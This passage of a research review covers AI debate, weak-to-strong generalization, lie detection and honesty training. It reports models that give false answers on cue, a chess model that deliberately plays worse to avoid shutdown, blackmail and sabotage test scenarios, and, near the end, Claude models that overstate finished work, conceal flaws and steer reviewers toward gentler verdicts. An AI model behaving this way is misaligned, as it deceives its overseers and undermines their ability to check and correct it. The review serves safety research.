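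Michael and colleagues also had more skilled debaters and longer exchanges. Of their 19 participants, 12 were on New York University's debate team. Raters could question the debaters and continue for as many rounds as they wanted. Consultants arguing alone for the wrong answer deceived the rater 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies where the rater chose wrongly, the rater had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent could supply it. Human debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

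GPT-4 did not show the same pattern in 2023. It quoted much less new material than people did and was bad at defending wrong answers. When it was the consultant, raters were correct 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. This weakness made consultancy look safer than it would be with a more capable model.

#### How much of the benefit comes from quotations

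Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a second copy of the model rated most persuasive. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story. Model judges were least accurate when shown only the arguments, more accurate when shown both arguments and quotations, and most accurate when shown only the quotations. The arguments helped the debater defending the wrong answer, which is consistent with what Parrish and colleagues found with people.

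Human raters also relied on quotations. Of the 16 who completed a survey, 81% said they based their decisions mostly on quotations. In 67% of the debates that raters got wrong, the debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, which was the most common cause of error. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is true, and the rater would have no way to find out.

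Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters, whereas the other two studies used people or prompted models. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its assigned answer. This is an approval reward, but an opponent competes for the same approval. Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points and nearly doubled the number of words the debaters quoted. Training a lone consultant to convince the judge did not improve accuracy, and the consultant's quotations became fewer and more repetitive.

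The debaters' ability to answer each other seems to have mattered little. When the judge read two consultancies side by side, one for each answer, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debates. One-round debates, in which nobody could reply, led to verdicts as accurate as two-round debates. The debaters seem to have learned to show the judge more of the story. That would be useful for an open question about a long record, but it's unclear what such a debater would do with a problem the rater can already see in full.

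### When the rater can see everything

Khan and colleagues had tried debate without hidden texts before they settled on QuALITY. On ten benchmarks, GPT-4 was less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered the questions directly, except on TruthfulQA. Judge and debaters were the same model, so this did not test an ability gap. They then had the weaker Claude 2 judge debates between copies of GPT-4, and again found no improvement on tasks such as MMLU. They suspected Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing arguments.

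A few months after Khan and colleagues published, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison at Google DeepMind, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge and debaters had the same text. The ninth used images that they could all see. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments, and four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, acted as judges.

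Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on both the hidden-text and the visible-text tasks. However, a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is easy to improve on. Whether debate is useful depends on how the judge does without help:

| Judge | Debate compared with no help, text hidden | Debate compared with no help, text visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Less accurate |
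| GPT-3.5 | More accurate | More accurate (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | More accurate | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as debaters) | More accurate | Less accurate |

The two judges in the middle rows provide the best evidence about ability gaps, because they were weaker than the debaters but could still follow them. Debate clearly helped both judges when the text was hidden, but helped only a little or not at all when it was visible. Debate also made no significant difference on the image task, where only Gemini 1.5 Pro could act as judge. Every judge was most accurate when it could read the article itself, so debate recovered only part of the accuracy lost by hiding it.

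A judge can be told about a mistake and still not understand it. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of them, the cause was a logical error by the judge. The losing debater had often pointed out exactly what was wrong with the other side's argument. When the evidence is in a hidden text, a rater who is shown the decisive quotation often has little left to do, but a rater who can see the whole problem still has to follow the reasoning and may be bad at that.

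People also find it hard to assess an argument on a subject they know little about. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones when listeners started with little confidence. False claims were relatively less persuasive only with people who were already confident of the truth. People who need help with open questions will usually start with little confidence.

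Kenton and colleagues also analysed cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it thought was right. It chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions and 84% of the visible-text ones, but judges were as easily convinced when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. On the hidden-text tasks, this made them less accurate overall than with the consultant alone. An assistant that is usually right can therefore be very useful on average while giving almost no protection against its mistakes.

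### Critics who can agree

The most recent study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026), used newer models and only visible problems. It tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model wrote a solution, a second copy of it acted as critic, and the weaker model acted as judge. Unlike the opponents in earlier debates, the critic could agree with a solution it thought was right. In the comparison, which the researchers call open consultancy, the stronger model defended its own solution without a critic.

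The stronger models solved between 60% and 74% of the problems, so a judge could look fairly accurate by accepting everything. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. For each of these two classes, precision is how often the judge is correct when it assigns that label, and recall is the share of the class that it labels correctly. They combine as

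F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. If 61 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 61%. But its F1 is 0.76 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.38.

In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems, bringing the number of comparisons to eight. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 when the judge saw only the solution, when it also saw the model defend the solution, and when it saw a full debate.

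| Task | Stronger model / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
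| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

On code and logic, debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy for three of the five pairs and made no difference for the other two. The 7-point gain comes from a rerun of the first code comparison with a simpler prompt, which improved the consultancy verdicts. Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. The critic's first comment was enough to produce the benefit, and later rebuttals changed little.

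For mathematics, whether debate appears useful depends on what it is compared with. With the gpt-oss pair, debate looks useful next to consultancy, but the judge did just as well with the solution alone. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, did 5 points worse with a debate than without one. Consultancy, in which a model defends its own answer, made these judges accept too much, so part of debate's apparent gain came from avoiding that harm. Compared with no assistance, debate clearly helped on logic and with the strongest code pair, and to a lesser extent with the same pair on mathematics.

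A commenter on the update objected that macro-F1 can favour a judge that accepts and rejects equally often, even if it is guessing. The researchers replied with plain accuracies, which also showed an improvement, though a smaller one than macro-F1 suggests. Debate raised accuracy over consultancy by 8 to 11 percentage points for the three successful code and logic pairs, and by about 1 point for the other two, a difference that was not statistically significant.

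#### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic has to classify solutions better than the judge does when it sees the solution alone, because otherwise the judge has nothing to gain from the critic's opinion. It isn't enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at writing them. That was true of every pair, but in the two unsuccessful code pairs, the critic and the judge were about equally good at classifying.

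The judge also has to check the critic's claims, for example by working through an input on which the critic says a program fails. The researchers looked for such checking in the judges' correct verdicts. In full debates, the judges in the three successful pairs checked at least 91% of the time. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. With a critic present, these two judges tended to summarise its opinion.

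Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The June update also casts doubt on how much the checking achieved. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was probably mostly accepting the critic's opinion without checking it, despite instructions to solve the problem for itself. The critic's mistakes may fall on harder problems, which would explain part of the drop. The review had found checking in 98% of this successful pair's correct debate verdicts, but it counted checks only where the judge ended up being right, so it provides little evidence about whether checking protects the judge from a mistaken critic.

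In all three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 in debates was within 3 points of the critic's. A trainer could have got about the same result by using the critic's opinion as the verdict. This is close to the simplifying assumption in the theoretical arguments that the rater always follows the advice. A judge that follows the critic this closely is only as reliable as the critic, and would be misled if the critic became dishonest on open questions.

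The commenter also questioned whether this was a debate, since neither side had to defend a wrong answer, and compared it to giving a grader extra support. The critics had no incentive to mislead anyone. Each critic also came from the same model family as its judge, so the two may miss the same mistakes.

### Choosing tasks that resemble open questions

A hidden-passage task is a reasonable substitute for a question about a long log or a thousand-page document if the rater can verify quotations and the record is reliable. The task is more realistic if no single sentence gives the answer, so Michael and colleagues excluded questions that readers could answer from one or two sentences of context. Questions like the one about bounty hunters are especially relevant because a person who asks whether an agent did anything harmful often needs to know that something is absent. The stories are far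 shorter than the records people would want help with, and Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would work as well with much more evidence.

To test an assistant whose only advantage is better reasoning, an experiment should use questions that raters often get wrong even when they can see the whole problem. Kenton and colleagues made two versions of GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. In one, the debaters had an expert's explanation of the correct answer that the judge couldn't see, and in the other nobody had it. Comparing the benefit of assistance on the two versions would show how much of it depends on having an explanation to quote. The version without the explanation is closer to an open scientific question, for which no expert has explained the answer.

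Experiments should compare a rater's verdicts with those the same rater reaches from the same evidence without the arguments. Otherwise, researchers can mistake a benefit from quotations for a benefit from reasoning, or debate can look useful only because it was compared with a harmful form of consultancy. Researchers should also report verdicts separately for cases where the assistant is wrong, and include assistants that are trying to mislead. A rater who never questions an assistant that is usually right can have a high average accuracy, but on open questions nobody knows when the assistant has stopped being right.

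Of these researchers, only Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters, and they trained and tested them on the same kind of hidden-passage question. The others measured assistance from people or prompted models. Kenton and colleagues also tried picking the most persuasive of four arguments, which imitates training only weakly, and it made no substantial difference to accuracy. None of these studies trained an assistant on hidden passages and then tested whether it could help with problems that the rater could already see.

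## Experiments on truthful answers to harder questions

Most experiments with trained assistants have tested them on the kind of task they were trained on. Researchers have tested transfer much more widely in models that answer questions themselves or choose between two answers, with no rater to persuade.

Those results are relevant to assistants because an assistant normally has to work out the right answer and state it to lead a rater to the right verdict, just as it would if it were answering the question itself. If the rater simply follows the advice, as some judges in Elasky and colleagues' debates seem to have done, advising is the same as answering.

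Answering a question truthfully differs from assisting a rater when the rater needs convincing. Xie and colleagues' critic became better at judging programs without becoming more helpful, so a model that answers hard questions truthfully might still explain them badly. A one-word answer also doesn't show how uncertain the model is. Good results from answering models therefore make transfer in assistants more plausible but don't establish it, and bad results are a reason to doubt it.

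Christiano designed his grid to distinguish cases where a model does not know the answer from cases where it knows but does not report it. Experiments with harder exam questions mostly measure ability, while experiments that give a model some reason to answer falsely come closer to measuring honesty.

### Training on easy questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested whether a model needs hard training questions to do well on hard test questions. They compared three accuracies on the same hard questions: *U* with no training examples, *H* after training on hard questions and *E* after training on easy ones. The share of the benefit that easy training recovers is

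(*E* − *U*) ÷ (*H* − *U*).

If a model gets 50% of the hard questions right without training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, then training on easy questions recovers 8 of the 10 percentage points gained by training on hard ones, or 80%.

The questions covered school science, college science and mathematics, general-knowledge trivia and school mathematics problems. With Llama 2 70B, the recovered share was usually between 70% and 100%. In the main experiments, the model saw only eight or ten solved examples in its prompt, and in others it trained on 160. Either number is too small to have taught it college physics. Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, and do so about equally well at every level of difficulty.

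Easy questions can even be the better choice for training, because answer keys for hard ones cost more and contain more mistakes. In one test, Hase and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of the high-school questions and 20% of the college questions in the training data. Training on the high-school questions then led to better results on college questions than training on the college questions themselves.

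The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions widened. On college science and mathematics questions, the recovered share was 74% with examples from eighth-grade science and 57% with examples from third grade. Hase and colleagues caution that the models may have seen some of the test questions before, and that the results may not extend to questions nobody can answer reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems.

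### The disagreement over difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less optimistic conclusion. They used a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. The test-takers were thousands of language models whose answers were already on a public leaderboard. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty β, the chance of a correct answer is

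*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(θ − β)</sup>).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. The method fits θ and β to all the recorded answers.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each of six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Models improved most on groups next to the one they had trained on. The improvement shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, whether the test questions were harder or easier than the training ones, and in some cases the trained model did worse than the untrained one. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made a 14-billion-parameter model worse at the easy ones.

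The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of difficulty | Mostly human, such as school grade, expert rating or number of reasoning steps | Answers from over 4,000 models per dataset |
| Levels of difficulty | Two or three | Ten |
| Main model | Llama 2 70B, without instruction training | Qwen2.5 14B, already trained to follow instructions |
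| Training | A few examples in the prompt, or 160 training examples | Five passes through a tenth of a dataset, changing all the model's parameters |
| Point of comparison | The same model trained on hard questions | The same model untrained |

Kordi and colleagues think the disagreement comes partly from how difficulty is measured. Questions that are hard for people often aren't hard for models. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems but at −0.08 on another. If school grade is a poor predictor of which questions are hard for a model, a "hard" test set will contain many questions that are easy for the model, and transfer to it will look good.

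This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also tried a difficulty measure based on models and got similar results. But their "hard" group was the hardest 30% of questions, so they didn't separately test the extreme gaps in difficulty that Kordi and colleagues did.

The two studies also compare results differently. Suppose training on hard questions raises accuracy by 1 percentage point and training on easy ones raises it by 0.8. Hase and colleagues' formula would give 80%, the easy gain as a share of the hard gain, while Kordi and colleagues would record a gain of almost nothing. On ARC, a set of school science questions that both studies used, Hase and colleagues found no difference between easy and hard examples in the prompt, and Kordi and colleagues found gains near zero, which can both be true. The cases where training made a model worse are harder to reconcile,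 although five passes through a narrow set of questions may do damage that ten examples in a prompt do not.

A question's difficulty for people affects whether anyone can write an answer key, while its difficulty for the model affects whether the assistant knows the answer. An assistant would be most valuable on questions that are hard for people and easy for the model. Kordi and colleagues' hardest questions are the ones that most models get wrong, so models may fail on them simply because they don't know the answers. Hase and colleagues' measures of human difficulty are more relevant here, but someone had already answered every question they used.

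The form of a question can also limit transfer, even when difficulty stays the same. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses planning problems such as finding the shortest time to make a dish when some steps can happen at once. The researchers wrote each problem in plain language, as a graph and as computer code. Small models trained on the graphs or the code did well on new problems in the same form but did not reliably improve on the plain-language versions, even though the same procedure solves all three.

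Some training on plain-language problems made a large difference. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on graphs and then on plain language solved 78% of the plain-language problems, compared with 70% for one trained only on plain language for the same number of steps. A model trained in the reverse order solved 43%. Many tasks with known answers involve code or mathematics, but people usually ask open questions in ordinary language.

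### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Hase and colleagues gave their models correct answers to easy questions. A trainer could instead label hard questions as well as possible and accept some wrong labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which Leike's proposals built on. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those faulty labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels.

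They measured success as the share of the gap between the small and large models that the faulty labels recovered:

recovered gap = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor).

"Student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on faulty labels, "supervisor" is the accuracy of the small model, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct labels. For example, if the supervisor were 60%, the ceiling 90% and the student 75%, the recovered gap would be (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or 50%. If the large model copied every mistake, the recovered gap would be 0%.

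On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the supervisor was only slightly weaker, but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. Results were worst for reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, with students usually recovering about 10%. This task is the most like a judge's, and much of ordinary training uses such predictions to set the reward.

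Burns and colleagues improved the language results by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method assumes that the student is usually right when it confidently disagrees with the labels. That was a reasonable assumption on these datasets, but nobody could check it on an open question.

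The students learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. Learning the supervisor's mistakes resembles the author policy, except that larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

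Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the problem may be harder with human supervisors. First, a future model will probably understand in detail how people think, which would make human mistakes easier to copy than a small model's. Second, GPT-4 had learned from text in which people answer questions like these correctly. Christiano had the same worry about his translation experiment.

The percentages are out of date in 2026 because current models are far more capable than GPT-4. The first concern has probably become more pressing, since models that understand people better should also be better at predicting their errors. The experiment still shows that a student can avoid copying some of its supervisor's errors, but it doesn't show how much a current model would copy people's errors. Burns and colleagues also presented their methods as proofs of concept that did not work in every setting.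 The 2026 studies of honesty described below instead train models on examples of honest or ethical behaviour.

### What reward models learned to prefer

High accuracy on a new subject doesn't show which rule a model has learned, so Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, looked for cases that would. They studied reward models, which compare two responses to an instruction so that a trainer can reward the better one. They built 69 pairs of datasets, then trained a reward model on the first dataset in each pair and tested it on the second.

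The pairs fall into eight categories. Six involve large but innocent changes: a different skill, higher-quality responses, harder instructions, unusual tasks, another language or format, and another context. The reward model often did very well on these. After training only on Python programming, LLaMA 30B picked the better response to questions about US history 84% of the time.

The other two categories are designed to mislead the reward model. In one, the response that follows the instruction is unlike what a typical person would write. In the other, a feature of good responses in training, such as brevity, is a feature of bad ones in the test. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks but not to answer in capitals, even though answering in capitals would earn $100. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, the reward model often preferred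 responses that disobeyed instructions like this one. It also favoured common human misconceptions, and preferred accurate answers when the instruction explicitly called for inaccurate ones.

Clymer and colleagues compared these choices with those of an untrained model that picks whichever response it rates as more predictable, meaning more like ordinary internet text. The trained model picked the same response as the untrained one on 70% of test examples. It picked the response that followed the instruction, which was the task it had trained for, on 66%. The more predictable response usually does follow the instruction, because there are many more ways to answer badly than well. Clymer and colleagues suspect that training draws on whatever kinds of helpful or agreeable writing were common in the model's earlier data, but they consider their evidence for this weak.

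Larger models transferred better across the innocent changes but, on average, no better across the traps. A trainer who tested only on new subjects would have seen steady improvement as models grew and missed the lack of improvement on the traps.

The researchers gathered 15 of the most difficult pairs into a benchmark and compared seven training methods. The best one, mass mean shift, looks for a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that separates good responses from bad ones. Relative to the model's full ability on each task, this method improved on the untrained model by 12% out of a possible 48%, compared with 4% for standard light fine-tuning. Mass mean shift was still close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 pairs.

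When Clymer and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of example, standard fine-tuning was right 94% of the time and mass mean shift 86%. Someone choosing between them by accuracy on held-out questions of the kind used in training would have picked fine-tuning, which transferred less well.

If an assistant trains against a reward model like this, such flaws matter more than average accuracy suggests, because the assistant can learn to exploit them.

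### Probes on models trained to answer falsely

Several methods in GENIES read a model's activations instead of relying on its answers. If the activations show what the model represents as true, a trainer could compare them with its answers to a rater. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* with models they had trained to give false answers on cue.

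The model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, the model learned to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high, so it would call 12 + 35 = 57 true and 12 + 35 = 47 false. The researchers used 12 tasks and eight base models, which gave 96 models.

They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations. In the most demanding test, the probes learned from Alice's easiest questions and had to identify the correct answers to Bob's hardest ones. For addition problems, the harder questions had larger numbers. The probes' training data contained no false answers or hard questions. Similarly, a trainer might have only easy questions that the assistant answered honestly.

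Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by how often they rated a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so that 0.5 is chance. Probes that followed Bob's false answers scored 0.53 on average, and probes with correct labels for Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe trained on easy questions scored 0.79. Measured in the same way as Burns and colleagues' gap, that recovers

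(0.79 − 0.53) ÷ (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76,

or 75% before rounding. The models therefore still carried much of the information needed to answer correctly while giving false answers.

Language models process text in a series of layers, and the results depended heavily on which layer's activations the researchers probed. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer even when Bob's name was present, but some probes on later layers tracked what the model was about to say. Both kinds of probe could score equally well on Alice's questions, where the model's answer is the correct one. To choose a layer without using Bob's answers, the researchers took the earliest one at which the probe came close to its highest accuracy on familiar questions.

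The experiment can't distinguish a probe for what Alice would say from a probe for what is true, because Alice is always right and both probes get the same score. The author policy and the truth policy tie for the same reason when the answer key is perfect. Mallen and colleagues also implanted the false answers through brief training on a simple cue, which may leave the correct answer easier to find than in a model that learned to mislead in some other way.

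#### Detecting other kinds of lie

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), by Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, tested transfer between different kinds of falsehood. The researchers got models to contradict answers they had given to neutral questions. In one test, a model playing chess learned that it would be shut down if its rating rose too high. It then chose a worse move and stood by it when asked whether it was its best move. Other models gave in to a user's mistaken opinion, or made up a reason for an answer they had picked because of a hint.

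The researchers trained models from the Gemma 3 family to say whether a statement in a transcript was a lie, using half of the types of lie for training and the rest for testing. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, detection rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for types in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 for new types, barely better than asking a model without this training. Adding more types of lie to the training data didn't help. Training on one case of a model pretending to lack a skill helped with another such case, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' own categories did.

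Some of the labels are uncertain, since a second check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them. Also, a model that invents a reason for its answer may not have access to the real one, and then it isn't hiding anything. But this lack of access doesn't explain all the results. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with no special training, so much of the evidence was available to a capable model.

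### Honesty training on models that withhold facts

Researchers usually have to create dishonest models before they can study them. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, instead studied Chinese models whose developers had already trained them to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts. When asked how government policy has affected Uyghur culture, one Qwen3 model usually said the government protects it, but occasionally described restrictions. These accurate answers suggest that the model had the information even when it answered inaccurately.

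The researchers wrote 90 questions on such topics and compiled more than 1,500 facts that a full set of answers should contain. They then trained the models on examples of honesty unrelated to China. In some examples, the assistant answered honestly even though its instructions encouraged deception, and in others it admitted that it had deceived the user earlier in the conversation.

The researchers asked each question ten times and counted a fact as revealed if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. For the smaller of two Qwen3 models, honesty training raised the share of facts revealed from 26% to 73%. The training data contained none of these facts, so the improvement came from what the model already knew. This is one of the clearest examples of honesty training carrying over to subjects it didn't cover.

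It is less clear that the model learned honesty as a general rule. Training on Alpaca, an ordinary set of chat examples, also made answers more truthful, though less so than the honesty examples did. Putting unrelated conversations in the prompt helped as well, but no method removed every falsehood. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of these methods work by disrupting the model's tendency to censor. If so, those methods would not help a model whose false answers have another cause.

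The same models could often recognise their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, the censored models did almost as well as an uncensored one. When they asked the smaller model whether it had just said anything inaccurate, it answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Hopkins and colleagues also found that models detected lies better when asked about someone else. An assistant might therefore give a rater a more honest opinion of an answer that doesn't appear to be its own.

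### Ethical training in unfamiliar situations

Honesty is part of a broader question about whether good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic, using fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases. The researchers trained copies of it on different kinds of example:

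| Training examples | Size, in tokens | Unethical actions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which it also gives good reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the first row, every example showed the AI refusing an opportunity much like those in the test, but the behaviour changed little. Adding an explanation of why the AI refused had a much larger effect.

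The training examples in the last row differ most from the test situation. In them, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, whereas in the test the AI has to act and can use tools. Training on these examples matched the result of training on test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and it did best on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios improved scores on those scenarios without a comparable improvement elsewhere. This is risky because it can hide a problem that the test would otherwise have revealed.

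Changing the situation was not enough by itself. A model wrote the advice by drafting a response and then revising it while consulting the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the revision, the rate of unethical actions was 19%, close to the starting rate.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on a large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Since the documents look nothing like the test, the training probably worked by changing what the model expects an AI to be like.

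Narrow transfer also appeared in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. All these tests measure whether a model behaves ethically, and a model that stopped blackmailing people could still overstate its confidence in an answer.

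### What separated broad from narrow transfer

Transfer was broadest when training had to bring out knowledge the model already had. Ten easy examples were enough for Llama 2 to use its knowledge of college science, and the censored models needed no new facts. But in Lin and colleagues' experiment, small models were learning to solve a type of problem that was difficult for them, and what they learned stayed tied to the form in which they had practised it. These results are more encouraging for questions where an assistant already has a good idea of the answer than for questions that are hard for it.

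The content of the examples also mattered. Hopkins and colleagues trained their detectors to produce a single letter, A for a lie or B for the truth, and many superficial patterns would produce the right letters on familiar cases. Kutasov and colleagues' best examples contained paragraphs of reasoning, which a superficial pattern would be much less likely to reproduce. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that the content of the examples caused the difference in transfer. The first two rows of Kutasov and colleagues' table are more direct evidence, because the situations were similar and the main change was the quality of the reasoning.

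The evidence on whether varied training data helps is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues consider diverse data crucial, and found that just adding descriptions of unused tools to chat-based training reduced misbehaviour by agents. Hopkins and colleagues found no benefit from combining many types of lie. Variety may help only when the examples share a principle that is easier for the model to learn than each type separately. Damani and colleagues' results on confidence training also suggest this, since their model learned to express doubt but adjusted it too little when questions became much easier or harder.

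Under the rater-accuracy reward, the assistant writes out reasons, as in Kutasov and colleagues' examples, but the reward depends only on a right-or-wrong verdict, like the labels for the lie detectors. A trainer who wants the reasoning to transfer would probably have to train on its quality too, as Shao and colleagues did with their critic.

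## Observations of models on hard-to-check work

Developers train current models heavily on tasks that a program can check, such as code with tests and mathematics problems with stored answers. People then use these models for research, planning and long software projects, where nobody can check the result quickly. Everyday use therefore tests, on a very large scale but without controls, whether honesty and usefulness carry over to such work. Training also includes tasks that people or other models grade imperfectly, and outsiders don't know the mix. If a model overstates its results, they can't easily tell which part of its training caused this.

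### Overstated success

The most detailed account is Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), which describes his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily check.

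In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to let users interrupt the program at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program went on using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and did no testing. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. It said it hadn't made the conversion, but only when asked whether it had.

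Other models failed to report obvious problems. One ran a script to set up new computers, got error messages showing that it had failed, and reported that the task was done. Another wrote a set of questions that each required several steps of reasoning, but included the answer to one step in the question itself. It presented a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw, then identified it at once when Greenblatt asked if there were any issues. A third merged several solutions to a problem and didn't clearly flag that one of them got its high score by cheating, so Greenblatt wasted time improving the result.

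Greenblatt had not seen these models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, although one case came close. He set up a check that let a model stop only after it stated that it had thoroughly completed the task, and it sometimes said so when it had not. The models also almost never said they were unsure how well they had done. An honest assistant has to report its doubts, so by that standard the models' reports on their work were dishonest even when every sentence in them was true.

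#### When another model reviews the work

A rater who can't check such work might ask a second model to review it, and that reviewer is then an assistant in the sense used here. Reviewers gave Greenblatt a reasonable picture in simple cases. On harder projects, the original model's write-up sometimes led them to credit the model with something it hadn't achieved, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Projects in which the model cheated achieved less but looked better, so reviewers' ratings could be a poor guide to real progress. When a model chose its own reviewer, it sometimes wrote instructions that led to a gentler review.

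Censored models and lie detectors also did better when judging someone else's statements, so a separate reviewer is still worth having. Greenblatt estimates that a mix of prompts and reviews designed for his own projects solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. He had to adapt them to each problem himself and expects a general-purpose version to work less well.

#### Poor grading, failed transfer or limited ability

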